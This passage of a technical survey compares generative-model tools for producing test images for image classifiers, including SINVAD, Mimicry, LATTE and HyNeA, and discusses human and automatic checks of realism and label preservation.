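Mimicry, the tool of Weißl and colleagues, uses the classifier's scores to decide where to go and StyleGAN's layers to decide how. It generates an image of the chosen class, checks that the classifier agrees, and notes which class has the second-highest score. Then it generates an image of that second class and blends the two intermediate latent vectors layer by layer:

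w′ = κ · w₀ + (1 − κ) · w_g

Here w₀ is the seed's latent vector, w_g is the target image's latent vector, and κ has a separate value for each layer. A κ of 1 keeps the seed's layer, and a κ of 0 replaces it with the target's.

Take a blue car for which "truck" is the second choice, and suppose that the target image shows a white truck. If κ is 1 for the layers that control shape and texture and 0 for those that control colour, the result should be a white car. If the tester instead lowers κ to 0.6 for the shape layers, the body starts to look like a truck's. A single κ for the whole vector would have to change everything together. (Truncation, which pulls w towards its average, is another way to control StyleGAN, at some cost in variety.)

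The tool starts with random values of κ and improves them with a genetic algorithm that has two goals. One is to minimise

|s₀ − s₁| / (s₀ + s₁)

where s₀ is the score of the seed's class and s₁ that of the class now in contention. Scores of 0.55 and 0.40 give 0.16, and scores of 0.48 and 0.47 give 0.01. The other goal is to find values of κ that differ from those already tried. The target class can change during the search if another boundary turns out to be closer. In practice the search often settled on values near 0 or 1, so many of its images combine nearly whole layers of the two originals.

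Neither goal considers what a person would see in the image. Mimicry also searches for ties between classes, so it counts an image just on the correct side of the boundary as a success even though the classifier labels it correctly.

### Mimicry against SINVAD

Weißl and colleagues ran both tools on five datasets with the same kind of classifier. Each tool could use up to 15,000 classifier predictions per test image and produced 10 images for every class. For ImageNet, they used only ten classes, mostly fish and birds, at 128 × 128 pixels.

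Their escape ratio, where lower is better, is the share of test images for which the seed's class is no longer one of the classifier's two highest-scoring classes. If a search that starts from a 5 ends with scores of 0.50 for "6" and 0.45 for "5", the image is still on a boundary of the 5s. If it ends with 0.50 for "3" and 0.45 for "8", the image has escaped and gives no information about the classifier's boundary around the 5s.

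The researchers also showed people 10 images per tool and dataset and asked them to select every class they recognised. About 20 people per dataset gave usable answers. In the table, "valid" means people recognised some class, and "label kept" means they recognised the seed's class.

| Dataset | Escape ratio: Mimicry | SINVAD | Valid: Mimicry | SINVAD | Label kept: Mimicry | SINVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
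| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 96.5% | 79.0% | 46.0% | 36.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 94.4% | 75.7% | 41.7% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 86.5% | 67.3% | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | 80.3% | 58.9% | 47.0% | 25.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.07 | 0.59 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 18.8% | 24.3% |

Mimicry did better on every measure for the first four datasets, but people recognised the seed's class in fewer than half of their judgements of Mimicry's images. On MNIST, they recognised the target class in another 42%, so most of the remaining images had crossed the class boundary for people as well as for the classifier.

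On ImageNet, Mimicry stayed near the seed's class far more reliably than SINVAD by the classifier-based escape ratio, but people recognised that class slightly more often in SINVAD's images. Weißl and colleagues explain that SINVAD mostly blurs a real photograph, and at this resolution a blurred shark is still recognisable. Mimicry mixes the features of two classes and can produce an object that nobody has seen before. The human sample of 10 images per tool is too small to settle the matter, since the difference between 18.8% and 24.3% amounts to about half an image.

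The escape ratios are clearer, but they depend on more than the generator. Mimicry's objective includes the scores of the seed's class and its rival, so it directly optimizes what the ratio measures, while SINVAD accepts any change in the classifier's answer. The version of SINVAD compared here also makes smaller mutations when it stops improving, and eventually ends the search. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it stopped as early as its settings allowed and left most of its budget unused, so a poor stopping rule may account for part of the 0.59.

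But SINVAD was much faster. It ran 15,000 iterations in 5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 8 seconds on ImageNet, while Mimicry took 81 and 413 seconds. Generator size doesn't explain the difference on CIFAR-10, where SINVAD's VAE had 83 million parameters and Mimicry's StyleGAN had 20 million.

### LATTE: one step and a codebook

LATTE, the tool of Duan and colleagues, returns to encoded real images but uses a VQ-VAE. It encodes the seed, encodes an image of another class (called the anchor), and divides the line between the two codes into 10 equal steps. The new code after E steps is

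z = z_seed + (E/10) · (z_anchor − z_seed)

By default E is 3. LATTE then replaces each position of the new code with the nearest codebook entry and decodes the result.

Replacing each value with the nearest codebook entry turns a small move across all positions into a large move at a few. Take the two-entry codebook of −1 and +1 again, and suppose the encoder gives −0.9 and −0.2 for two positions of the seed, while the anchor has 0.8 at both. Moving three tenths of the way from the seed to the anchor gives −0.39 and 0.10. The first value is replaced with −1, as in the seed, but the second switches from −1 to +1. Positions that start close to a codebook entry tend to keep it, while those near the midpoint between two entries switch completely.

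LATTE generates images without guidance from the classifier. It makes one move per anchor for thousands of anchors, then runs the classifier on the resulting images. The images don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can process them in large batches.

For the main comparison, Duan and colleagues took 100 seeds that each classifier had labelled correctly and counted every generated image that the classifier labelled differently from its seed.

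| Dataset and classifier | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, LATTE found 29% more images that changed the classifier's prediction than Mimicry did, and about eight times as many as SINVAD. It found at least one such image from every seed, compared with 98% of seeds for Mimicry and 43% for SINVAD. It was also the fastest, taking 9.6 seconds, compared with 41.8 for Mimicry and 13.5 for SINVAD.

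These are changed predictions, not confirmed failures, and their share of the tests is unclear. The stated budget could mean 10,000 tests for each of the 100 seeds or 10,000 tests in total, so 5,513 could be either 0.6% or 55% of the tests. The count for LeNet-5 is also inconsistent, at 2,875 in the main comparison and more than 4,300 in a later experiment with the same default setting.

In place of human judgement, Duan and colleagues measured "semantic drift". They used DINOv2 to turn the seed and the generated image into lists of features, and calculated

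drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists

Identical lists give 0. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.103 for LATTE, 0.124 for SINVAD and 0.142 for Mimicry, and the order was the same on MNIST and ImageNet. The standard deviations on CIFAR-10 were between 0.05 and 0.06, so the three distributions overlap a good deal.

Low drift makes it more plausible that an image has kept its class, but does not prove it. A short stroke that closes the top of a 4 turns it into a 9 while changing little of the image. A new background behind a car could change the features far more without changing the class. Nobody has determined how much drift corresponds to a change of class on these datasets.

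Drift does help to show the effect of the step size, E. As Duan and colleagues raised E from 1 to 5, the number of changed answers levelled off when E reached around 3 or 4, while the drift kept rising, to about 0.29 on MNIST. Beyond 5, the images increasingly resembled the anchor. They chose 3 as a compromise, but a tester could choose the value on better grounds by having people judge a sample of images at each step size.

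They also compared VQ-VAEs with an ordinary VAE of matching size. The VQ-VAEs had better FID and better Density, which measures how many generated images fall where real ones are common. This supports choosing a VQ-VAE for image quality. But they did not count failures in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the codebook helps LATTE find them or whether the many anchors would work as well with an ordinary VAE.

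### Why the two comparisons do not rank VAEs and GANs

In the comparison by Weißl and colleagues, a GAN tool beats a VAE tool on most measures. In that of Duan and colleagues, a VAE-type tool finds more changed predictions than the same GAN tool. If the family decided the outcome, the VAE-type tools should have finished together, and instead they finished first and last. The tools differ in almost everything else as well:

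| | SINVAD | Dunn and colleagues | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | VAE | Conditional GAN | Conditional StyleGAN | VQ-VAE |
| Seed | Encoded real image | Generated image | Generated image | Encoded real image |
| What changes | Any entries, at random | Outputs of six early layers | Blend of two images, layer by layer | One step towards another image |
| Guidance from the classifier | Predicted class | Gradients | Scores | None |
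| Goal | Nearest changed answer | Chosen wrong class, by a margin | A tie | Any changed answer |

LATTE and Mimicry use similar methods, despite their different generators. With E = 3, LATTE's formula gives 0.7 · z_seed + 0.3 · z_anchor, which is Mimicry's blend with κ set to 0.7 everywhere. Mimicry chooses its target and searches for the best weights, while LATTE fixes the weight and tries many targets. SINVAD, which is less successful than either, moves in random directions, whereas LATTE and Mimicry move towards a real or generated example of another class. This difference may matter more than the type of generator.

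Each paper's way of counting also favours its own new tool. The escape ratio favours images that stay on a boundary of the seed's class, which Mimicry aims for and SINVAD does not. LATTE's count includes only images that change the classifier's answer, so it leaves out a Mimicry image that reaches a near-tie on the correct side of the boundary. Duan and colleagues say they compare complete testing pipelines, not search strategies alone.

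The search method can also make a large difference within one family of generators. When Duan and colleagues counted disagreements between two FashionMNIST classifiers, CIT4DNN, another VAE tool, found 2,696 and SINVAD found 676. Riccio and Tonella came closer to a controlled test by using the same GAN, BigGAN, to generate ImageNet pizzas with both SINVAD's search and the method of Dunn and colleagues, which changes internal features. People accepted all 20 images from Dunn and colleagues' method. They agreed on only 10 of SINVAD's 20 images and accepted 6 of those. Because the generator was the same, the difference must come from how the tools used it, although 20 images per method is a small sample.

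The reverse experiment, running one of these searches on several generators, would show what the type of generator contributes. It looks feasible, because Dunn and colleagues say a VAE could replace their GAN if its images were good enough, and LATTE's step between two codes would work just as well between two StyleGAN vectors, without the codebook. People would then have to judge the images from each combination of search and generator.

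## Controlling diffusion models through noise, prompts and gradients

A VAE or a GAN produces an image in one pass, so a tester can change only the latent vector or, as Dunn and colleagues do, the values passed between layers. A diffusion model builds its image over many steps and usually receives a prompt at each one, so the tester can intervene in more ways.

| What the tester changes | Usual effect |
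|---|---|
| Starting noise | A different picture that fits the same prompt |
| Prompt | A named change, such as snow or a new background |
| Guidance scale | The prompt shapes the image more or less strongly |
| Early or late denoising steps | Layout changes early, appearance late |
| An added control network | Shape, pose or layout follows a second input |

### Why noise alone gives coarse control

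A random search changes all the starting values at once, and none of them corresponds to the weather or the colour of an object. If the classifier mislabels a pizza image, the toppings, the lighting and the table may all have changed, and the tester doesn't know which change caused the error.

The search can also leave the region where the model works well. Weissl and colleagues calculated this risk for the noise-mutating search of Maryam and colleagues. They treat a noise vector as abnormal if it is longer than 99% of random ones, a threshold of about 129.6 for this model. By their calculation, the probability of an abnormal vector is above one half after 28 rounds, the average number in one of their ImageNet experiments.

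That estimate may be too high because its formula uses the step size δ as the variance of the added noise, whereas Maryam and colleagues multiply standard normal noise by δ, which makes the variance δ². With their larger step of about 0.011, 28 ordinary mutations would make only about 2% of vectors abnormal, compared with 1% at the start. Doubling the step when the search stalls is a greater danger, since after four doublings in a row a single mutation pushes a typical vector over the limit. The images are therefore most likely to degrade when the classifier is hard to fool.

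### Prompts and the selection of hard images

The tester can use a prompt to specify what to change in an image. To build the benchmark ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues combined 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials in prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used the object named in the prompt as each image's label.

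Most of these images were easy to classify. CLIP, a network that matches images with text and can also act as a classifier, was right on 94% to 96% of them, compared with 75% of real ImageNet photographs. The researchers therefore kept only images that four models all got wrong. Graduate students removed bad images, and 679 crowd workers checked the labels. The workers accepted an image if they recognised the main object as the named class or if the object could serve the same function. On the remaining 4,835 images, a ResNet101 classifier was 12.6% accurate, down from 67.7% on ImageNet. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision Transformer, fell from 72.1% to 12.0%.

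The selection accounts for much of these drops. Zhang and colleagues also picked out the real ImageNet photographs that the same four models got wrong. A version of CLIP not used in the selection scored 11.1% on those photographs and 21.9% on ImageNet-D. ImageNet-D is a useful collection of hard images, but a tester can't use it to measure how often a new background causes an error.

### Turning up the snow

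In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of named changes, such as snow, more directly by applying them to the same image at increasing strength. Adding "in heavy snow" to a prompt can't do this reliably, because a prompt has no setting for the amount of snow and the object may change shape or move even if the starting noise stays the same.

They instead trained a LoRA correction, called a slider, for each combination of class and change. If θ stands for the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.0, the adjusted model uses

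θ + s · θ_LoRA

where s is the strength. At s = 0 the model draws the ordinary image, and raising s to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 gradually adds the snow. The slider stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps. Those steps settle the layout while the noise is still strong, so the object keeps roughly its original shape and position while its appearance changes. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes, six kinds of bad weather and eight styles, such as cartoon and tattoo. Training the 1,400 sliders took about 2,000 hours of graphics-card time.

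A strong slider can destroy the object it is meant to alter. To remove such images automatically, the researchers run four checks on each image. Two compare it with text, one naming the class and the other naming both the class and the change. The other two compare it with the unaltered image, one using CLIP features and the other DINOv2 features. The filter rejects an image that fails at least two checks. On images that people had labelled, it removed 88% of those that no longer showed their class and 12% of those that still did. A filter that used only CLIP's comparison with text removed 90% of the first group and 36% of the second. Because this simpler filter wrongly discarded more of the hard images, it made the classifier look more robust than it was.

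Of 420,000 generated images, 192,168 remained. The researchers had two people check each image in a random sample of 300 and counted three as no longer showing their class. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 14 changes, along with the share of images in which people could clearly see the change.

| Strength s | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change clearly visible | – | 24% | 49% | 76% | 84% |
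| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| Large classifier built on DINOv2 | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

Accuracy hardly falls at first, partly because the change is often too faint to see. Errors then increase gradually with snow, while the cartoon style causes many at around s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some classifiers may be answering "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That answer is not clearly wrong for a cartoon of a fox, even though the fox is easy to recognise.

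Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather with real weather. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV, a dataset of real photographs, scored 68% on the dataset's bad-weather photographs. On generated images of the same kinds of object, it scored about 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and stayed above 68% at greater strengths. They attribute the gap to other difficulties in the real photographs, such as partly hidden objects and poor image quality. Another possible reason is that the generator tends to keep the named object easy to see, whatever the weather.

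Naming a change in the prompt doesn't fully isolate it either, because generators learn from images in which some things usually occur together. A request for snow may also bring in mountains or dim light. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always attribute a classifier's failure to the change they asked for.

### What the guidance scale does

At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the guidance scale sets how far the program exaggerates the difference:

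n̂ = n_θ(c_t, t, ∅) + g · [n_θ(c_t, t, τ(y)) − n_θ(c_t, t, ∅)]

Here c_t is the noisy code at step t, τ(y) is the encoded prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and g is the guidance scale. With g = 0 the prompt has no effect, with g = 1 the model uses its ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger values push the image further from what the model would have generated without one. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced this method, called classifier-free guidance, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, where they write w for g − 1. They trained one network to predict both with and without the class label by randomly omitting the label during training, and found that omitting it from 10% or 20% of the training examples worked better than omitting it from 50%.

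In the two-value example, suppose the prompt asks for +1. At x = 0.5 and noise level s = 2, the estimate of the clean image is 0.12 without the prompt and 1 with it. Guidance combines these estimates as it does the noise predictions, giving 0.12 + 0.88g. The result is 1.35 for g = 1.4 and 3.2 for g = 3.5, both beyond any value in the data. In this example the overshoot disappears as the noise falls, because the two estimates converge. In real images some of it may remain, which could help explain the saturated colours that Ho and Salimans saw under strong guidance.

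They measured the effect on a model trained on 128 × 128 ImageNet images. The Inception Score in the table rises when an ImageNet classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes.

| Guidance scale g | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

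A little guidance improved both measures. Stronger guidance made the images easier to classify but less varied, and FID got worse. High guidance therefore suits a tester who needs seeds with reliable labels, but it tends to remove the unusual examples on which a classifier might fail. Low guidance keeps more of those examples but also produces more images that don't show the requested class.

The best guidance scale may differ between models, and testers have chosen very different values. Dünkel and colleagues used 7.5 throughout, whereas Maryam and colleagues lowered theirs to 1.4 during the search. This low setting may cause some of the label loss in a noise search. A tester can check by repeating the search at several scales and having people judge the resulting images.

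### Adding a control network

An exact pose or outline is hard to specify in words. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets the user supplement the prompt with an image, such as an edge drawing, a stick figure or a depth map. A tester could use it to keep the outline of a teapot while changing its material through the prompt.

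ControlNet freezes the original diffusion model and makes a trainable copy of part of it. If a block F with weights Θ normally turns x into F(x; Θ), the combined block produces

F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

where c is the control input, Θ_c are the weights of the copy, and Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. At first the added term is zero, so the model draws exactly what it drew before. Training then strengthens the connections little by little, and the frozen weights keep what the model learned from billions of images. For Stable Diffusion, this takes about 23% more memory and 34% more time per training step than training the model without a ControlNet.

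A tester can use a released ControlNet for common inputs such as edges and poses. Training one for a new kind of control requires images paired with their control inputs. This is a problem when the goal is to find unexpected failures, since the tester would need examples of them in advance.

### HyNeA: training a control network for each test

HyNeA, from Weissl and colleagues, avoids paired data by training a new control network for every test image. The classifier under test supplies the training signal. For ImageNet, the steps are:

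1. Generate an image from random noise and a class label, and check that the classifier assigns it that class.
2. Copy blocks of the diffusion model into a control network and join the two through layers that start at zero. Use the classifier's output as the control input, after a small trainable layer has reshaped it into a grid.
3. Generate the image again with the control network attached, and run the classifier on it.
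4. If the classifier's answer has changed, save the image and stop.
5. Otherwise, calculate a loss, trace its gradient back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and adjust the control network's weights. Return to step 3.

The diffusion model itself never changes. The loss for a new image x′ that started as x is

L = √(Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) − log p_target(x′)

where the sum runs over all pixel values and p_target is the classifier's score for a chosen wrong class. Raising that score from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the second part of the loss from 3.0 to 0.69. The first part discourages large changes to the picture. Both have a weight of 1, so the balance between them depends on the image size. In a 256 × 256 colour image, changing every value by just 0.01 adds about 4.4 to the loss.

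Using a classifier's gradient in this way could favour changes that matter to the classifier but mean little to a person. Ho and Salimans point out that an older form of guidance, which steered diffusion models with such gradients, can be regarded as an adversarial attack on the classifier. *Generative Models* adds that a classifier may ignore most of an image as long as it predicts the class. HyNeA makes its changes through the diffusion model rather than directly to the pixels, which should help keep them natural, but people still have to judge the result.

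HyNeA needs a classifier through which the tester can calculate gradients, and enough memory to trace them through the whole denoising process. SINVAD, Mimicry and the search of Maryam and colleagues are black-box methods that need only the classifier's answers or scores. A tester who can reach a classifier only through an online service cannot run HyNeA on it directly, but could generate tests with a substitute classifier and try them on the real one. ImageNet-D suggests this could work, since images that fooled several models often fooled others too.

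The learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each update, also needs tuning. On ImageNet, very low rates took up to 20 minutes per test, while high ones were much faster but made the images less realistic.

### HyNeA against Mimicry and GIFTbench

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which blends StyleGAN vectors, and with GIFTbench, the packaged version of the noise-mutating diffusion search. They used ten ImageNet classes and three classifiers: WideResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-M and ViT-L/16. GIFTbench covered only teddy bear and pizza, the two ImageNet classes for which it had an adapted Stable Diffusion model.

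In this study, the escape ratio is the share of tests in which the classifier predicts a class outside its top two for the original image. Diversity is the variance of the test images' features in a ResNet trained on ImageNet.

| Classifier and tool | Changed answers | Escape ratio | Diversity | Seconds per test | Classifier queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50: HyNeA | 100% | 0 | 0.179 | 94 | 25 |
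| Mimicry | 82% | 0.52 | 0.147 | 109 | 2,498 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 0.84 | 0.102 | 206 | 700 |
| EfficientNetV2-M: HyNeA | 100% | 0 | 0.190 | 98 | 25 |
| Mimicry | 95% | 0.12 | 0.149 | 110 | 2,485 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 0.84 | 0.099 | 190 | 282 |
| ViT-L/16: HyNeA | 100% | 0 | 0.184 | 64 | 17 |
| Mimicry | 90% | 0.25 | 0.151 | 121 | 2,529 |
| GIFTbench | 100% | 0.75 | 0.130 | 213 | 318 |

HyNeA needed far fewer queries because a gradient shows how to change every weight at once, whereas a random search has to try many images to find a useful direction. The time saving was much smaller because each HyNeA query generates an image and then traces the gradient back through every step. Gradients matter more when generation is slow. Weissl and colleagues estimate that Mimicry's search would take about 1,149 seconds per ImageNet test if it used a diffusion model instead of StyleGAN.

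The escape ratios mostly reflect each tool's objective. HyNeA's loss rewards one particular wrong class, while GIFTbench stops at any wrong class. Diversity is also hard to compare, because if the researchers pooled all the classes, a set of fish, birds, pizzas and teddy bears would have a higher variance than one with only pizzas and teddy bears, whichever tool generated it.

They then asked people whether each image showed the intended class and how realistic it looked.

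| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label preservation | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| "Unsure" answers about the class | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Images judged | 20 | 20 | 4 |

Eleven people judged half of the images and nine judged the other half. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. HyNeA's lead over both tools in label preservation and realism was statistically significant.

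The result for GIFTbench is based on about 40 judgements of four images. Its average and spread match 17 "yes", 3 "unsure" and 20 "no" answers, with each "unsure" counted as half. If everyone had changed their mind about one image, the score would have moved by about 25 points. Asking more people about the same four images would not show whether those images were typical.

Maryam and colleagues had obtained better results with the same method. In their own study with the larger step size, 86% of the valid pizza images and 56% of the valid teddy bear images kept their label. These figures exclude the few images that people judged invalid or disagreed about. The classifiers may explain part of the difference. The earlier searches took an average of 13 rounds for pizza and 7 for teddy bear, versus 11 to 28 in the later comparison, and a longer search gives the noise more chances to drift.

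### The diffusion model or the search?

The realism ratings give little support to the idea that diffusion models make better tests than GANs. HyNeA, which uses a diffusion model, scored higher than the GAN-based Mimicry. But GIFTbench, which also uses a diffusion model, scored only 0.05 above Mimicry and 0.31 below HyNeA.

On ImageNet, HyNeA used REPA-E, a Transformer-based diffusion model from 2025 that performs very well on that dataset, while GIFTbench used an adapted version of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. HyNeA's search also used gradients and a penalty for moving away from the original image, and GIFTbench's search used neither. People's ratings of each generator's unaltered images would show how realistic the images were before the search began.

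A test on road scenes in the same study comes closer to separating the two explanations, because HyNeA and GIFTbench both used the same fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 model and the same prompts. The system under test was an object detector. On average, HyNeA changed all of the detector's five most confident answers, and GIFTbench changed 72% of them. HyNeA also altered the images less. Its average distance from the original on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, was 0.31, compared with 0.45 for GIFTbench. HyNeA was faster too, at 113 seconds per test against 175, although GIFTbench's images were slightly more diverse (0.102 against 0.094). So HyNeA's method of control has an advantage even without a newer generator. However, no people judged these images, and a result for an object detector may not carry over to an image classifier.

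On photographs of faces, HyNeA changed the targeted attribute, such as glasses or a smile, in every test, even though it used an older, unconditional diffusion model. GIFTbench did so in 47% of tests and Mimicry in 1%. Mimicry needs a target image with the desired attribute, and its generator offered no way to request one. Its low success rate was therefore due to missing conditioning and doesn't show a general weakness of GANs.

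Gradients can also work well with a GAN. Dunn and colleagues' tool follows the classifier's gradient, and when Riccio and Tonella tested it, all 20 of its BigGAN pizza images were valid and kept their label. Pizza is only one easily recognised class, but the result shows that a tester can preserve labels on ImageNet without a diffusion model.

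## Checking that an image is realistic and keeps its label

Only people can confirm a failure, but a tester can reduce their work by adding an automatic screen:

1. Run a program that flags images unlike the classifier's training data. Have people check a sample of the flagged images before discarding the rest.
2. Show each remaining image to several people who don't know the classifier's answer. Ask whether it shows anything from the classifier's domain and, as a separate question, which class it shows.
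3. Mix in a few images with obvious answers, and ignore anyone who gets these wrong.
4. Combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance, and report the images on which people disagree as a group of their own.

The two questions in step 2 may need different people to answer them. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that looks for defects in photographs of power-line equipment and had used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to its pictures. Two trained labellers could spot distorted scenes and invented objects, but they could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked, so experts from the company had to check that for every image the labellers had passed.

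### Screening with a VAE's reconstruction error

A VAE can screen images as well as generate them. When trained on the classifier's training images, it reconstructs similar images accurately and dissimilar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unlike the training data. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa brought this check to image classifier testing in 2021, in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Their decoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel, and the score is the probability density of the original image under those values. A high score suggests that the image resembles the training images.

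The tester then needs a threshold. Dola and colleagues take a second dataset known to be invalid, such as FashionMNIST's images of clothes for a digit classifier, and try many thresholds on the valid and invalid images together. They keep the threshold with the highest F-measure, which balances wrongly accepted images against wrongly rejected ones. SelfOracle, a similar tool first built for self-driving cars, doesn't require an invalid set. It fits a gamma distribution to the errors on the training images, and the tester chooses what share of images like the training ones to wrongly reject. If the tester chooses 1%, the threshold is the error that only 1% of the fitted distribution exceeds.

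By this measure, an average of 42% of the tests from three pixel-changing tools were invalid. Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to the objective of one of them, DeepXplore, so that it searched for images that caused errors but still resembled the VAE's training data. The modified tool found more than five times as many valid tests on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same VAE was used to guide the search and to judge the results, so these gains don't show that a person would consider more of the images valid.

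The share of images judged valid depended heavily on the method used to check them. For three of four MNIST classifiers, the VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of the digits from DLFuzz, the tool that adds noise. PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, rejected all of them. Riccio and Tonella later had two people assess each of 100 DLFuzz digits, and both assessors called the digit valid in 99 cases. Real MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so slight noise there is very unusual compared with the images a model was trained on, but people can still read the digit.

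Reconstruction error also cannot detect a changed label, because it measures how well an image fits the training data as a whole. A 5 that has turned into a neat 6 fits very well. In the two-value example, a search that starts at −1 and ends at +1 produces an image that a good VAE rebuilds perfectly.

A VAE used to check images may also be biased towards images made by other VAEs. A VAE's decoder tends to leave out the fine detail that another VAE would fail to rebuild, so VAE-made images should get low reconstruction errors even when they are blurred. Riccio and Tonella's results are consistent with this bias but don't prove it. Their two validators accepted at least 97% of SINVAD's VAE-made digits, but they also accepted at least 90% of the digits from Dunn and colleagues' GAN, and people found most of SINVAD's digits valid too. Until someone measures the bias, a comparison of VAEs with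 GANs or diffusion models should not depend on a VAE to check the images.

### How people judged five test generators

Riccio and Tonella's study is the most detailed check of automatic validators against human judgement. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz, DeepJanus, SINVAD and Dunn and colleagues' method on MNIST and SVHN until each had produced 100 misclassified images per dataset, all meant to show a 5. For ImageNet, they left out DeepJanus and ran the other methods until each had produced 20 misclassified images, all meant to show a pizza.

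Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 crowd workers with approval ratings above 95%. Each survey contained an attention check, and two workers judged every image. For digits, the workers chose one of the ten classes or "not a handwritten digit" (or "not a house number"). ImageNet has too many classes to list, so for its images they chose between the intended class, the classifier's answer, another real object and no real object. Riccio and Tonella dropped an image if the two workers disagreed about whether it was valid.

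They report percentages of the images that survived each stage. Converted back into counts, the results are:

| | DeepXplore | DLFuzz | DeepJanus | SINVAD | Dunn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, of 100: assessors agreed | 93 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| valid | 75 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 93 |
| valid and still a 5 | 69 | 98 | 89 | 56 | 50 |
| SVHN, of 100: assessors agreed | 68 | 73 | 76 | 74 | 75 |
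| valid | 52 | 70 | 46 | 67 | 61 |
| valid and still a 5 | 41 | 35 | 4 | 6 | 28 |
| ImageNet, of 20: assessors agreed | 20 | 20 | – | 10 | 20 |
| valid | 18 | 20 | – | 6 | 20 |
| valid and still a pizza | 17 | 19 | – | 5 | 20 |

Of 1,080 recorded failures, 537 (about half) were confirmed. Far more of the rest were rejected because their labels had changed than because the images were invalid. Validity percentages can also hide how many images the rule for disagreements excluded. SINVAD's 90% on SVHN, for example, is 67 of 74 images, with another 26 left out. DLFuzz did best on MNIST largely because it barely changes its seeds.

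The automatic validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people judged most images valid, so a program that accepted every image would also have agreed with them often. The last column below shows how often, calculated from the human verdicts. All figures are averages over the tools.

| Agreement with people | Dola and colleagues' validator | SelfOracle | Accepting everything |
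|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |

On MNIST, both validators accepted all 19 images that people rejected. Among the images on which people agreed, the validators rejected only ones that people could read. On SVHN, SelfOracle rejected 75 of DeepJanus's 76 black-and-white contours, although people recognised a house number in 46 of the 75. On ImageNet, neither validator rejected anything. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on photographs as varied as ImageNet's learns to rebuild almost any texture or edge, so it also rebuilds an incoherent patchwork of them.

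These results are a strong argument against using a reconstruction-error validator alone to discard images. Ghobari and colleagues use the VAE's error as one of 13 measures of the difference between an original image and its altered version. A small classifier learns from people's verdicts on a sample which combinations of measures indicate a valid change. It classifies the cases where its confidence is high and passes a batch of the others to a person. It is then retrained on the new answers, and the cycle repeats.

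On the power-line images, this reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the set and 99% when they labelled 43%. On altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 49% and 82% to reach the same accuracies. These figures include the images that people labelled, which count as correct, so at 82% the program handled only the remaining 18%. It still made much better use of the labels than a threshold on VAE error alone. Ghobari and colleagues tested changes in weather and image quality, so a tester who changes latent vectors would need to label a new sample first.

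### What FID can say about realism

To compute FID, a program turns each image into 2,048 Inception feature values and calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those values for the real set (r) and the generated set (g). The distance is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature it reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

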